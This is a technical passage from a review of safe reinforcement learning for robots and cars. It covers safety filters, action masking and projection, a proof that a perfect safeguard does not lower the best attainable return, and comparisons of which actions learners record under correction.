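They also changed the mask so that its rays start from the arm's current position instead of the centre of the safe set. Shrinking an action therefore shortens the movement but keeps its direction, and the arm stands still only if the policy proposes standing still. Where the safe region extends beyond the reach of a single action in the proposed direction, the mask does not change the action, which avoids much of the ray mask's alteration of safe proposals. If the procedure runs out of time before its test succeeds, the arm moves towards the middle of the shape found so far, away from likely collisions.

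In tests with two arms and three policies, in simulation and on hardware, this safeguard reduced performance less than half as much as an existing state-of-the-art one. This is evidence that a ray mask disturbs a finished controller less. However, Beaudin and colleagues added the mask only to policies that already performed well, and did not train any policy with it. Whether a controller would also learn better with this version of the mask is still untested.

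## Whether hard correction limits the performance a controller can reach

Engineers often expect a safeguard to reduce performance. Oh and colleagues cite four papers from 2019 to 2023 for the view that hard safety constraints interfere with learning and lower the final return a controller can reach. Experience with finished controllers partly supports this view. A controller trained without its safeguard may repeatedly choose the same unsafe action, and the safeguard overrides it each time, so the machine jerks back and forth, which engineers call chattering.

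The view that hard correction limits performance combines two possible losses. First, the safety rule itself can lower the best possible return. A car that must drive around a playground arrives later than one that may cut across it, however the rule is enforced. Second, a controller that learns under constant correction might end up worse than the best controller that obeys the rule. Oh and colleagues prove that this second loss is zero if the safeguard is perfect and the learner eventually finds the best policy.

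### The filtered decision process

The designer wants the highest expected return from a controller that never fails. With $\mathcal{F}$ for the set of failure states, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[s_t \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } t] = 1.$$

The constraint rules out even very rare failures. If the system starts in $\Omega^*$, the largest control-invariant set that avoids failure, the policies that satisfy the constraint are exactly those that choose only from the safe action set. Such a policy never leaves $\Omega^*$. Any other policy has some chance of leaving, and no policy can rule out failure from outside $\Omega^*$.

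A *perfect safeguard* is a rule $\phi$ that turns the proposed action into the executed one and meets two conditions in every state of $\Omega^*$:

$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every action } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The safeguard executes only safe actions and never changes a proposed action that is already safe. A safeguard that always stops the machine also executes only safe actions, but it overrides safe proposals.

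The *filtered decision process* describes the world as the learner experiences it with this safeguard switched on. The learner may propose any action, and the next state and the reward are those of the executed action:

$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s,\phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a)).$$

When the car is 42 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, a safeguard that uses projection makes it coast whether the learner proposes 0, +1 or +3 m/s², and each proposal earns the reward for coasting. The learner doesn't need information about the safeguard, because in its data the accelerator has no effect at that distance.

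### Why the best returns coincide

The best return in the filtered process equals the best return a safe policy can get in the original problem. It cannot be higher, because the car executes only safe actions whatever the policy proposes, so the policy and the safeguard together act as a safe policy in the original problem. The safeguard also leaves safe actions unchanged, so every safe policy gets the same return in both settings, and the best return cannot be lower.

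The formal proof uses the equation that the best return $V$ satisfies in each state. In the filtered process it is

$$V(s) = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big]\Big\},$$

and in the original problem it is

$$V(s) = \sup_{b \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,b) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, b\big]\Big\}.$$

As $a$ runs through all actions, $\phi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the safe ones, so the two right-hand sides are equal. Because $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two best returns are equal at each state of $\Omega^*$.

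The theorem also covers learners that stop short of the best policy, as real ones do. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered process, then the policy and the safeguard together come within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return in the original problem. The guarantee applies to the policy and the safeguard together, so the designer has to keep the same safeguard in place after training.

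Oh and colleagues also prove that training is safe with any learning algorithm if every episode starts in $\Omega^*$. The filtered process is an ordinary decision process with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards, so any algorithm that converges on such processes converges on the filtered one too.

### The form of correction does not change the ceiling

The definition doesn't specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so both full braking and the nearest safe action satisfy it. With a perfect safeguard, replacement and projection therefore have the same best attainable return. Projection maps several proposed actions to the same safe action, which is known as action aliasing. This may make the best policy harder to find, but the policy remains attainable.

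Two forms of correction from the earlier comparisons don't strictly meet the definition, but the argument still holds for both. Random replacement has no fixed $\phi(s,a)$ for an unsafe proposal, but the average result of several safe actions can't beat the result of the best one, which the learner can propose directly. A rescaling mask breaks the second condition because it turns a safe proposal to coast into braking. Every safe action can still be reached by some proposal, though, which is all the equality of the two equations requires. A box-shaped mask that covers only a twentieth of the safe actions puts the rest out of reach, so it can lower the best performance the controller can achieve.

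In the walking task of Stolz and colleagues, the ray mask did far better than random replacement under the same power limit, although in principle both could have reached the same return. The gap must therefore come from learning: the limited number of training steps, the way the algorithm explores, how much information the data contain about each proposal, or how easily a network of a given size can represent the policy. Better training could narrow such a gap, but longer training won't help if a safeguard rejects actions that the best policy needs.

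### What an overcautious safeguard costs

Suppose the car starts at rest 100 metres from the wall and has to stop just in front of it as soon as possible. The best plan is to accelerate at 3 m/s² until the car must brake at 5 m/s² to avoid hitting the wall. The top speed $v$ then satisfies $v^2/6 + v^2/10 = 100$, which gives 19.4 m/s. The car starts to brake 37.5 metres from the wall, and the trip takes 10.3 seconds.

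To allow for wet roads, a designer designs the safeguard for brakes that manage only 2.5 m/s². The safeguard then accepts only states with $v^2 \le 5d$, instead of $v^2 \le 10d$. On a dry road, the car now reaches this limit 54.5 metres from the wall, at 16.5 m/s. The best safe action there is to keep accelerating, but the safeguard rejects it. The car has to brake gently the rest of the way, and the trip takes 12.1 seconds. With a reward of −1 per second and no discounting, the best attainable return falls from −10.3 to −12.1, a loss of about 17%.

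How much a cautious safeguard lowers the best achievable return depends on whether the best behaviour runs near the edge of the safe set. A robot 60 cm wide can pass through a 90 cm doorway with 15 cm to spare on each side. A safeguard that requires 10 cm of clearance on each side leaves this route open, while one that requires 20 cm blocks it. If the route through the doorway takes 10 steps and the way round takes 40, and the goal is worth 100 points at a discount factor of 0.99, blocking the doorway lowers the best return from 91 to 68. If there is no way round, the best return drops to zero. The share of safe actions that a safeguard rejects is therefore a poor guide to how much it lowers the best return, because blocking a single doorway can matter more than everything else it blocks.

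*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the theorem directly. In its task, a point moves along a line with its acceleration limited to between −1 and 1, and must stay between positions −1 and 1. The reward rises towards positions 2 and −2, which are out of bounds, so the best safe controller stays as close to the edge as it can. The task is simple enough that this controller is known exactly. The other controllers are policies trained using PPO with different safeguards, with three seeds each.

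| Controller | Return | Share of runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO with an exact barrier function | −219.40 | 100% |
| PPO with a learned safeguard | −220.64 | 100% |
| PPO with a simplified barrier function, strict setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| PPO with a simplified barrier function, loose setting | −187.46 | 0% |

With the exact safeguard, the learner came within 0.03 of the optimum, as the theorem predicts. The simplified barrier function ignores the limit on acceleration. Its strict setting lowered the return by about 10%. Its loose setting raised the return above the safe optimum, but only because the point left the permitted range in every run.

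Zhang and colleagues also tested a simulated humanoid with 29 joints walking near forbidden zones. Without a safeguard, it earned 2,428 points and stayed out of the zones in 80% of runs. As they loosened a simplified barrier function in four stages, the return rose from 2,094 to 2,373 and the share of safe runs fell from 99.95% to 94.8%. With their learned safeguard, the humanoid earned 2,365 points and 99.95% of runs were safe. Part of this advantage may come from training, since the walking policy had trained with the learned safeguard, whereas the barrier function was added to a policy that had already been trained. When a policy for driving a simulated car in circles no longer trained through the safeguard, its return fell from 19.2 to 9.0.

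For a safeguard that someone adds to a finished policy, *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) gives a bound on the loss:

$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge J(\pi) - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma A}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\delta}.$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $A$ is the most by which a single action can be better or worse than the policy's usual behaviour, and $\delta$ measures how far the safeguard shifts the distribution of actions. The bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $A = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it permits a loss of 1,400, although the discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 100. For a bell-curve policy under projection, $\delta$ is infinite whenever the safeguard moves some share of the proposed actions to a single point on the boundary. The bound therefore gives a designer little assurance that a controller trained without the safeguard will perform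 well with it.

Some recent safeguards try to limit their own caution. The one in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) simulates the proposed action, draws $N$ possible continuations at random, and intervenes only if none of them is safe. If

$$N \ge \frac{2}{p}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 1\Big),$$

then, with confidence $1-\beta$, an intervention means that at most a share $p$ of the continuations it might have drawn were safe. For $p$ = 1% and 99.9% confidence, that takes 1,582 samples. The remaining 1% can still include the best plan. When the car is about 40 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, the only safe continuation is some four seconds of full braking. Purely random draws would practically never find it, so such a safeguard would step in earlier than necessary. The quality of the sampling matters as much as the number of samples. *Dyna-Style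 Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes another route and trains the safeguard itself by reinforcement learning, with a reward that favours restricting the controller as little as possible.

### Convergence and a fixed environment

The convergence result depends on the same conditions as the original proofs. These proofs exist for methods such as Q-learning with a table of values, and they require suitable step sizes and enough visits to every relevant state and action. There is generally no such proof for large neural networks on a robot, with or without a safeguard. The theorem therefore removes one reason for a poor final controller but doesn't resolve the ordinary difficulties of deep reinforcement learning. It also applies only to the end of training, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work.

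The safeguard also has to stay the same throughout. If it learns alongside the policy, it may later reject an action it once accepted, so the filtered process is no longer a fixed environment. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by freezing their safeguard during each policy update, but it still changes between updates.

When a controller faces an opponent, its best policy depends on what the opponent does. Wu, Yang and colleagues extend the theorem to contests between two robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026). If both robots have perfect safeguards, an equilibrium of the filtered game (a pair of policies where neither robot gains by changing only its own) is also an equilibrium among all safe policies. The result doesn't cover an opponent that might break the safety rules.

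### Goal and Circle

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a small car in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. The controller sets the torque of two wheels. In *Goal*, the car has to reach a fixed target without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In *Circle*, it gets more reward the faster it drives along a circle and the closer it stays to the line, and it again must not cross the wall.

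The controller receives 72 sensor readings in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many to calculate $\Omega^*$ exactly. Oh and colleagues therefore trained one network to estimate the margin to failure and another to act as a fallback controller. They used these to build two safeguards, which both replace an unsafe proposal with the fallback controller's action. The *value-based* safeguard relies on the estimated margin. The *rollout-based* safeguard simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback controller, and accepts the proposal only if the car comes almost to a standstill without an accident. A stationary car is safe, so this check doesn't depend on an accurate margin estimate.

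They trained the policies with SAC and compared them with two methods without safeguards. The first was SAC with episodes that end at the first violation, so the learner loses all later rewards. The second was constrained policy optimization (CPO). Constrained reinforcement learning methods like CPO maximise the return while trying to keep the expected cost of violations within a budget, so a policy can meet the budget on average and still crash occasionally.

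Each method had five seeds and a budget of 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

| Method | Return on Goal | Return on Circle | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout-based safeguard | about the same as plain SAC | highest | none |
| SAC with value-based safeguard | about the same as plain SAC | about the same as plain SAC | some, but fewer than without a safeguard |
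| Plain SAC | among the highest | well below the rollout-based safeguard | most on Circle, second most on Goal |
| CPO | much lower | very little | most on Goal, second most on Circle |

When CPO trained for longer, it caught up on Goal and reached the level of plain SAC on Circle.

The comparison with plain SAC is more informative than the one with CPO because the learning algorithm is the same. CPO's slow progress may have little to do with how it handles safety, since it is an on-policy method, which needs more data, and its networks had layers of 64 units, compared with 256 in the SAC networks.

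The value-based safeguard let some violations through, and the rollout-based one rejects any action from which its own fallback controller can't stop within 100 steps, even if a better fallback could. Neither hurt performance, which suggests that an imperfect safeguard can be permissive enough for tasks like these. The experiments can't show that the controllers reached the best safe return, because nobody knows what it is. On Circle, plain SAC had levelled off below what safe driving allows, since the return was higher under the rollout-based safeguard.

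The count of violations, which stayed at zero, starts only after the fallback controller has trained for two million simulated steps, 13 to 20 times the budget for the task itself. A designer can reuse the safeguard for many tasks without repeating this training, as long as the car and the hazards stay the same.

Later comparisons with constrained reinforcement learning support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues argue that when one policy has to learn both safety and the task, an update that improves one can undo progress on the other. On their circling task, the learned safeguard kept every run safe, while every method that put safety into the policy's objective had violations. Wu and colleagues had two simulated four-legged robots race for each other's touchdown line, where a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Policies trained with a safeguard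 won more often than policies from eight other safe-learning methods. This game suits safeguards particularly well because breaking a safety rule also means losing.

### The safety layer of 2018

The idea that protection can help a learner is older than the theorem. Dalal and colleagues compared their safety layer with unprotected DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, and with DDPG plus reward shaping. The reward shaping penalized the controller whenever it came within a certain distance of a boundary. In two tasks, one along a line and one inside a cube, a ball had to follow a target that jumped to a new place every two seconds. In the other two, a spaceship had to fly to a target between walls. An episode ended as soon as the ball or ship crossed a boundary.

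With the safety layer, the controller broke no constraints on any task with any of the ten seeds, and it learned much faster. On the spaceship tasks, no other method learned. The ship earned 1,000 points for reaching the target and nothing before that, so a learner whose episodes keep ending at a wall rarely reaches the reward. Reward shaping made matters worse on these tasks. Dalal and colleagues tried six widths for the penalty zone. All left many violations, and the best width varied between tasks with no clear pattern.

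Much of this advantage probably comes from the rule that a violation ends the episode. The protected learner could finish its episodes, so it gathered far more useful experience. If crossing a boundary had only reduced the score, the other two methods would have had a better chance of matching it.

The safety layer was also overcautious, but this happened to be harmless. It started to correct the ball outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9, although the ball could safely go from 0 to 1. The target always appeared between 0.2 and 0.8, so the best policy did not require moving the ball into the areas where the layer was overcautious.

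These margins were necessary because the layer checks only the next step, and they are harder to choose for a machine that takes many steps to stop. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues later tried the method and CPO on quadrotor tasks, and neither converged. They suspect this was because the tasks have many dimensions and the drone is hard to keep safe. They mention the result only in passing, so it is weak evidence about how well the method could do after careful tuning.

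### Whether protection speeds up learning

A safeguard can speed up learning by preventing unproductive actions. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, the rollout-based safeguard made learning much faster on Circle but not on Goal. They suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. Circle rewards speed near a wall, so an unprotected learner often hits the wall. On Goal, the shortest path to the target often avoids the obstacles, so there are fewer bad attempts to prevent.

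*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated car that drifts round a bend with its rear tyres sliding. A DDPG policy proposes how sharply the car should turn and estimates the grip of the road. A predictive safety filter then adjusts the turn to keep the car on the track, and a conventional controller steers the car. With the filter, the policy learned in fewer episodes and reached a higher reward. In an 18-second test, the car's average heading error was 41.7% lower with the filter than without it, and its average distance from the path 26.0% lower.

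The filter did not always keep the car within the intended 1.5 metres of the path. Early in training, some episodes ended because the car had strayed more than 5 metres. To reduce computing time, the filter treats the car's speed and rate of rotation as constant when predicting its motion. It also penalises sudden changes in the planned turn, so some of the improvement may come from smoother commands rather than from safety. Training took 19 hours and 15 minutes with the filter and 16 hours and 43 minutes without it. Needing fewer episodes helps most where each one is expensive, as on a real car.

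In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) tested masking in small grid worlds, with five PPO runs per setting. Their shield calculates each action's risk, which is the probability of an eventual accident if the learner takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It removes every action whose risk exceeds a threshold.

In one world, the learner crosses slippery ground next to lava. With a shield set to a risk threshold of 1% or 0.1%, it earned high rewards early and had few accidents. Without a shield, it eventually reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. These shields are looser than a perfect safeguard, which would accept no risk. Because the threshold applies to each action separately, risks can add up. Fifty actions that each carried an independent 1% chance of an accident would make an accident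 about 40% likely.

In the other world, the learner has to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent, and the shield permits no risk. The shielded learner soon reached the goal reliably. The unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low. But the two started with different information, because Pranger and Könighofer computed the shield from a complete model of the grid and every move the opponent could make, while the unshielded learner had to work these out from the times it got caught.

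## Which action and reward the learner records

When a safeguard corrects an action, the designer must have chosen whether the learner records the proposed action, the executed one or both, and whether to lower the reward. For some algorithms, this choice affects the trained controller more than whether the safeguard replaces the action or projects it.

### The four learning tuples

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. In the table, $a$ is the proposed action, $\tilde a$ the executed one and $p$ a correction penalty.

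| What the learner records | Tuple | Name in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | $(s,\ a,\ r(s,\tilde a),\ s')$ | naive |
| Proposed action with penalty | $(s,\ a,\ r(s,\tilde a) - p,\ s')$ | adaption penalty |
| Executed action | $(s,\ \tilde a,\ r(s,\tilde a),\ s')$ | safe action |
| Both | one tuple with $a$ and the penalty, one with $\tilde a$ and no penalty | both |

If the proposed action was safe, $a$ and $\tilde a$ are the same, so the choice makes no difference. The survey lists the tuple used by 13 earlier replacement and projection methods that are not tied to one application. Six recorded the proposed action with a penalty, five recorded it without one, and two recorded the executed action.

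The learner can accurately record either the proposed action or the executed one. When the car proposed +2 m/s² at 42 metres but coasted, the tuple with the proposed action gives the result of proposing +2 m/s², and the tuple with the executed action gives the result of coasting, which is the argument for recording both.

Recording the executed action doesn't work with a rescaling mask. If the learner proposes +2, the car executes about −0.6, but if it proposes −0.6, the car brakes at more than 2 m/s². A tuple containing −0.6 would therefore teach the learner the wrong result for proposing −0.6. For this reason, Krasowski and colleagues compare the four tuples only for replacement and projection.

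### On-policy learners need the proposed action

An accurate record can still be the wrong one for a given algorithm. On-policy methods with a stochastic policy estimate the direction of improvement as

$$\nabla_w J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_w}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s)\big].$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is the *advantage*, or how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. The second factor, the *score*, is the direction that makes the action more likely. The formula averages over actions drawn from the policy, but an action substituted by the safeguard was not drawn from it.

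Suppose the policy is a bell curve with mean $\mu = 0.9$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.2$, and the safe actions end at 0.5. The policy proposes 0.95 and the machine executes 0.5. For a bell curve, the score with respect to the mean is $(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$, where $x$ is the recorded action:

$$\frac{0.95-0.9}{0.04} = +1.25, \qquad \frac{0.5-0.9}{0.04} = -10.$$

If the step went better than expected, recording the proposed action would raise the mean slightly, while recording the executed action would lower it by eight times as much.

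Learning from the executed action lowers the mean, bringing the policy closer to the safe actions, only when the advantage is positive. If the step went worse than expected, the update raises the mean, moving the policy further from the safe actions.

These errors don't average out when the learner records executed actions. A policy's own samples fall above and below its mean equally often, so their scores average to zero. If the critic rates a state one point too low, every outcome there looks one point too good, but the effects on the mean cancel. In the example, about 98% of proposals exceed 0.5, so nearly every executed action is exactly 0.5 and the average score is about −10. The same critic error then pushes the mean steadily down, and the opposite error pushes it steadily up.

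Random replacement can make the problem worse because it may pick an action further from the proposal. If the machine executes −0.5, the score is −35. PPO limits how much one batch of data can change an action's probability, which limits the damage but doesn't correct the direction of the change.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accordingly state that on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action.

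### Off-policy learners can use executed actions, but with a gap

Off-policy methods can learn from a record of coasting regardless of whether the policy or the safeguard chose to coast. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest treating the safeguard as an expert whose actions the learner may record.

The critic's training target needs one adjustment. It contains the value of the action that the policy would take next, and that action may also be unsafe. Markgraf and colleagues note that a critic for executed actions requires the next action to pass through the safeguard too:

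$$y = r + \gamma\, q\big(s', \phi(s',a')\big),$$

where $a'$ is the next proposal and $\phi$ the safeguard's rule. Without this step, the target would include the critic's guess about an action that the machine will never execute.

The larger problem arises when the learner updates the policy. A critic trained only on executed actions has no data on unsafe ones, and Markgraf and colleagues point out that its values outside the safe action set are meaningless. Yet a standard deterministic method such as TD3 updates the policy using the critic's slope at the policy's own output, even if that output is unsafe. At 42 metres, the critic has been trained only on accelerations from −5 to 0 m/s². If higher accelerations were better within that range, the critic may well extrapolate that +2 is better still, and +3 better again. Ordinarily the learner would try +3, get a poor result and correct the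 estimate. The safeguard prevents the attempt, so the error can persist.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in a system with two learned policies. A task policy, trained with SAC, pursues the goal. A separate critic estimates the risk of a future violation, and when a proposed action's risk exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy chooses the action instead. If the task policy learned from the executed actions, it would never connect its own proposals with their results and might keep proposing the same unsafe actions.

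One solution is to store each step twice, once with the proposed action to train the task policy, and once with the executed action to train the recovery policy and the risk critic. The executed action suits the risk critic because it estimates what actions do to the machine, while the proposed action suits the task policy because it has to learn what its proposals lead to.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested how much this choice matters in a simulated task where a robot has to pull out one block without toppling the others. When the task policy learned from executed actions instead, the robot rarely succeeded. This is strong evidence for that task, but they don't report the comparison for any other.

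Because the recovery policy and the risk critic keep learning in such a system, the same proposal may lead to different actions at different times. Old records of proposals can therefore become inaccurate, a problem that records of executed actions avoid as long as the machine doesn't change. With a fixed safeguard, both kinds of record remain valid.

### How projection disrupts Q-learning

*Q-learning* is an off-policy method without a separate policy network. It estimates the value of every action and picks the one with the highest estimate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) examines what happens if a safeguard projects that action onto the set of safe actions.

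Suppose the learner has found the correct values for all safe actions, the only ones it can observe. If the highest estimate belongs to a safe action, the controller behaves optimally. If it belongs to an unsafe action, projection replaces that action with the closest safe one, which may not be the best safe action because projection considers only distance, not value.

This can happen even if the estimates are right everywhere. Take a machine with two motors whose commands $x$ and $y$ may add up to at most 1, and let the value of an action be

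$$q(x,y) = -(x-1)^2 - 10\,(y-1)^2.$$

The action with the highest value is $(1,1)$, which breaks the limit. Projection moves it to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has a value of −2.75. The best safe action is about $(0.09, 0.91)$, with a value of −0.91. The second motor matters more to the task, so nearly all of the cut in power should come from the first, but projection cuts both equally.

Gros and colleagues propose choosing the best safe action directly:

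$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(s) = \arg\max_{b \,\in\, \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} q(s,b).$$

If the values are correct for safe actions, no safe policy can do better than choosing the highest-valued safe action in each state, since a better policy would have to pick a safe action with a higher value in some state. The learning target must also be computed using only safe actions in the next state. With a finite list of actions, this amounts to masking, and the computer only has to compare the values of the permitted actions. With continuous actions, finding the highest-valued safe action is harder than projection, because a neural network's value estimate can have many separate peaks within the safe action set.

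Q-learning needs no change if it records proposed actions and the safeguard is fixed. It then estimates the value of proposing an action, including what the safeguard does to it. In the two-motor example, it would learn that proposing $(1,1)$ is worth −2.75 and proposing $(0.09, 0.91)$ is worth −0.91, and would choose the latter. Krasowski and colleagues cite Gros and colleagues for the claim that Q-learning needs no change if it records proposals, but Gros and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They call projection generally disruptive for Q-learning. Their argument applies to a learner that estimates the values of executed actions and ignores the safeguard when choosing an action.

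### Policy gradients that allow for the safeguard

For methods that adjust a policy directly, Gros and colleagues derive corrections that make the gradient right for the policy and the safeguard together. With a deterministic policy, the corrected gradient is

$$\nabla_w J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_w \pi_w(s)\; M(s)\; \nabla_a A(s,\tilde a)\big].$$

The matrix $M$ describes how the executed action responds to a small change in the proposal. When the safe action set has flat sides, $M$ keeps the part of the slope along the active boundary and removes the part across it.

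At $(0.5, 0.5)$ in the two-motor example, the slope is $(1, 10)$, so following it would increase power to both motors. $M$ turns it into $(-4.5, 4.5)$, which shifts power from the first motor to the second without exceeding the limit. An update without $M$ would also push the proposal further beyond the limit. That does not change the executed action in this state, but the same network parameters determine actions in other states, where the change may do harm. This is why Gros and colleagues call the uncorrected gradient biased.

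A stochastic policy poses a different difficulty. Projection piles up many proposals on single points of the boundary, so the executed actions have no ordinary probability density there, and the score of an executed action is not well defined. Gros and colleagues prove that the correct gradient is

$$\nabla_w J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,\tilde a)\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s)\big].$$

The learner should calculate the advantage from the executed action and the score from the proposed action. In the bell-curve example, it should therefore multiply the advantage of executing 0.5 by the proposed action's score, +1.25, rather than by the executed action's score, −10.

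The proof replaces projection with a smooth approximation that sends different proposals to different safe actions. The density of an executed action is then the density of its proposal times a factor for how much the approximation stretches or squeezes the space. This factor doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so it disappears from the gradient of the log density. The approximation can come arbitrarily close to true projection, which gives the result.

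For on-policy methods, this supports the simplest of the four tuples. A method such as A2C, a basic on-policy algorithm, trains its critic to rate states instead of actions, and calculates the advantage from the rewards and these ratings. If it stores the proposed action with the reward the executed action earned, it already follows the formula. Markgraf and colleagues prove that for such methods the updates are identical whether the safeguard counts as part of the environment or the policy.

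The theory shows that a wrong gradient is biased, but not how much the bias reduces performance. Gros and colleagues say that the loss depends on the problem, and they don't investigate it. Their one simulation, of a system with two state variables, illustrates the corrected stochastic gradient but doesn't compare it with an uncorrected one.

### The four tuples compared

Krasowski and colleagues tested how the choice of recorded action and reward affects learning on the pendulum and the planar quadrotor. In the quadrotor's training curves, averaged over all five algorithms, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest return and the lowest intervention rate, with both replacement and projection. It also beat the average of the learners without a safeguard. Recording the executed action, alone or alongside the proposed one, seemed to help with projection but made results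 worse with replacement.

The trained quadrotor controllers' results show which algorithms were responsible. Each cell gives the return, where closer to zero is better, with the intervention rate in brackets. Replacement here means substituting a random safe action. DQN is a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and PPO appears once with continuous actions and once with a finite list of actions.

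| | Proposed | Proposed with penalty | Executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Replacement** | | | | |
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
| PPO, list | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.07 (1%) | −0.07 (0%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.16 (5%) |
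| Average | −0.18 (8%) | −0.16 (6%) | −0.25 (36%) | −0.24 (17%) |
| **Projection** | | | | |
| PPO, continuous | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) | −0.44 (68%) | −0.39 (57%) |
| PPO, list | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.44 (74%) | −0.35 (16%) |
| TD3 | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.21 (28%) | −0.21 (28%) |
| DQN | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.05 (0%) |
| SAC | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.20 (49%) |
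| Average | −0.24 (37%) | −0.21 (24%) | −0.27 (44%) | −0.24 (30%) |

The damage from recording executed actions was almost entirely confined to PPO, the only on-policy algorithm tested. With replacement and a list of actions, PPO's return fell from −0.13 to −0.42, and the safeguard intervened in 82% of steps instead of 2%. The policy had not learned to propose safe actions, which is what one would expect from the bias in the bell-curve example.

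The table also qualifies the finding that recording executed actions helps under projection. It helped the three off-policy algorithms by only 0.01 to 0.04, which is no more than the typical variation between episodes. It harmed PPO under projection too, and the average over all five algorithms is slightly worse than with proposed actions. The harm to PPO is clearer on the pendulum. Under projection, continuous PPO reached −0.06 with no interventions when it recorded proposed actions, but only −1.14 with interventions in 76% of steps when it recorded executed ones.

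Krasowski and colleagues' advice fits these numbers better than the averaged curves do. They recommend recording the proposed action with a penalty where possible, and the executed action only for off-policy methods. The case for the penalty is less clear than the case against recording executed actions in PPO, because the penalty made little difference to the return of TD3 or SAC in the table. It did help SAC when a backup controller supplied the replacement action, raising the return from −0.21 to −0.17 and cutting the intervention rate from 17% to 4%. Their penalty was a constant, and on balancing tasks like these, penalising unsafe proposals also pushes the controller towards the goal.

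The kind of task may also explain why SAC did equally well with all four tuples here, while the SAC policy of Thananjeyan and colleagues rarely succeeded when it learned from executed actions. On the quadrotor, a critic trained only on safe actions will tend to assign the highest values to the middle of the safe set, so even its extrapolation beyond those actions may steer the policy back inside. A robot that has to reach between blocks gets its reward close to the danger, so the same extrapolation can lead it to keep proposing actions that the safeguard rejects.

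## How projection hides differences between unsafe actions

A learner can record the right action for its algorithm and still have no direction in which to improve. Projection sends many unsafe proposals to the same safe action, so the results don't show which proposal was closest to being safe. This is called *action aliasing*. Markgraf and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) analyzed its effect under two ways of connecting a safeguard to a learner. In a *safeguarded environment*, the learner treats the safeguard as an unknown part of the world it acts on. In a *safeguarded policy*, the safeguard is the last layer of the policy, and gradients pass back through it.

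### A flat stretch in one dimension

Take a task that lasts a single step, so that the value of an action is simply its reward. Actions run from −1 to 1, and those from −1 to 0.5 are safe. The reward depends on the executed action:

$$r = -(\tilde a - 0.2)^2.$$

The best action, 0.2, is well inside the safe range. Suppose the policy proposes 0.9. Projection turns this into 0.5, which earns −0.09. A proposal of 0.6 or 0.95 would have earned −0.09 too. As a function of the proposal, the value is

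$$q(a) = \begin{cases} -(a-0.2)^2 & \text{if } a \le 0.5,\\ -0.09 & \text{if } a > 0.5.\end{cases}$$

Without a safeguard, the slope at 0.9 would be −1.4, which would lead the learner to propose less. With projection, the slope is zero, so a learner that follows it stays at 0.9 and keeps executing 0.5, although its reward would increase as soon as its proposal fell below 0.5.

The flat stretch is accurate, since 0.6 and 0.9 have the same effect on the machine. It is a problem only when a better action lies outside it. If the best action were 0.8 instead of 0.2, 0.5 would be the best safe action, and every proposal above 0.5 would earn as much as any safe controller can.

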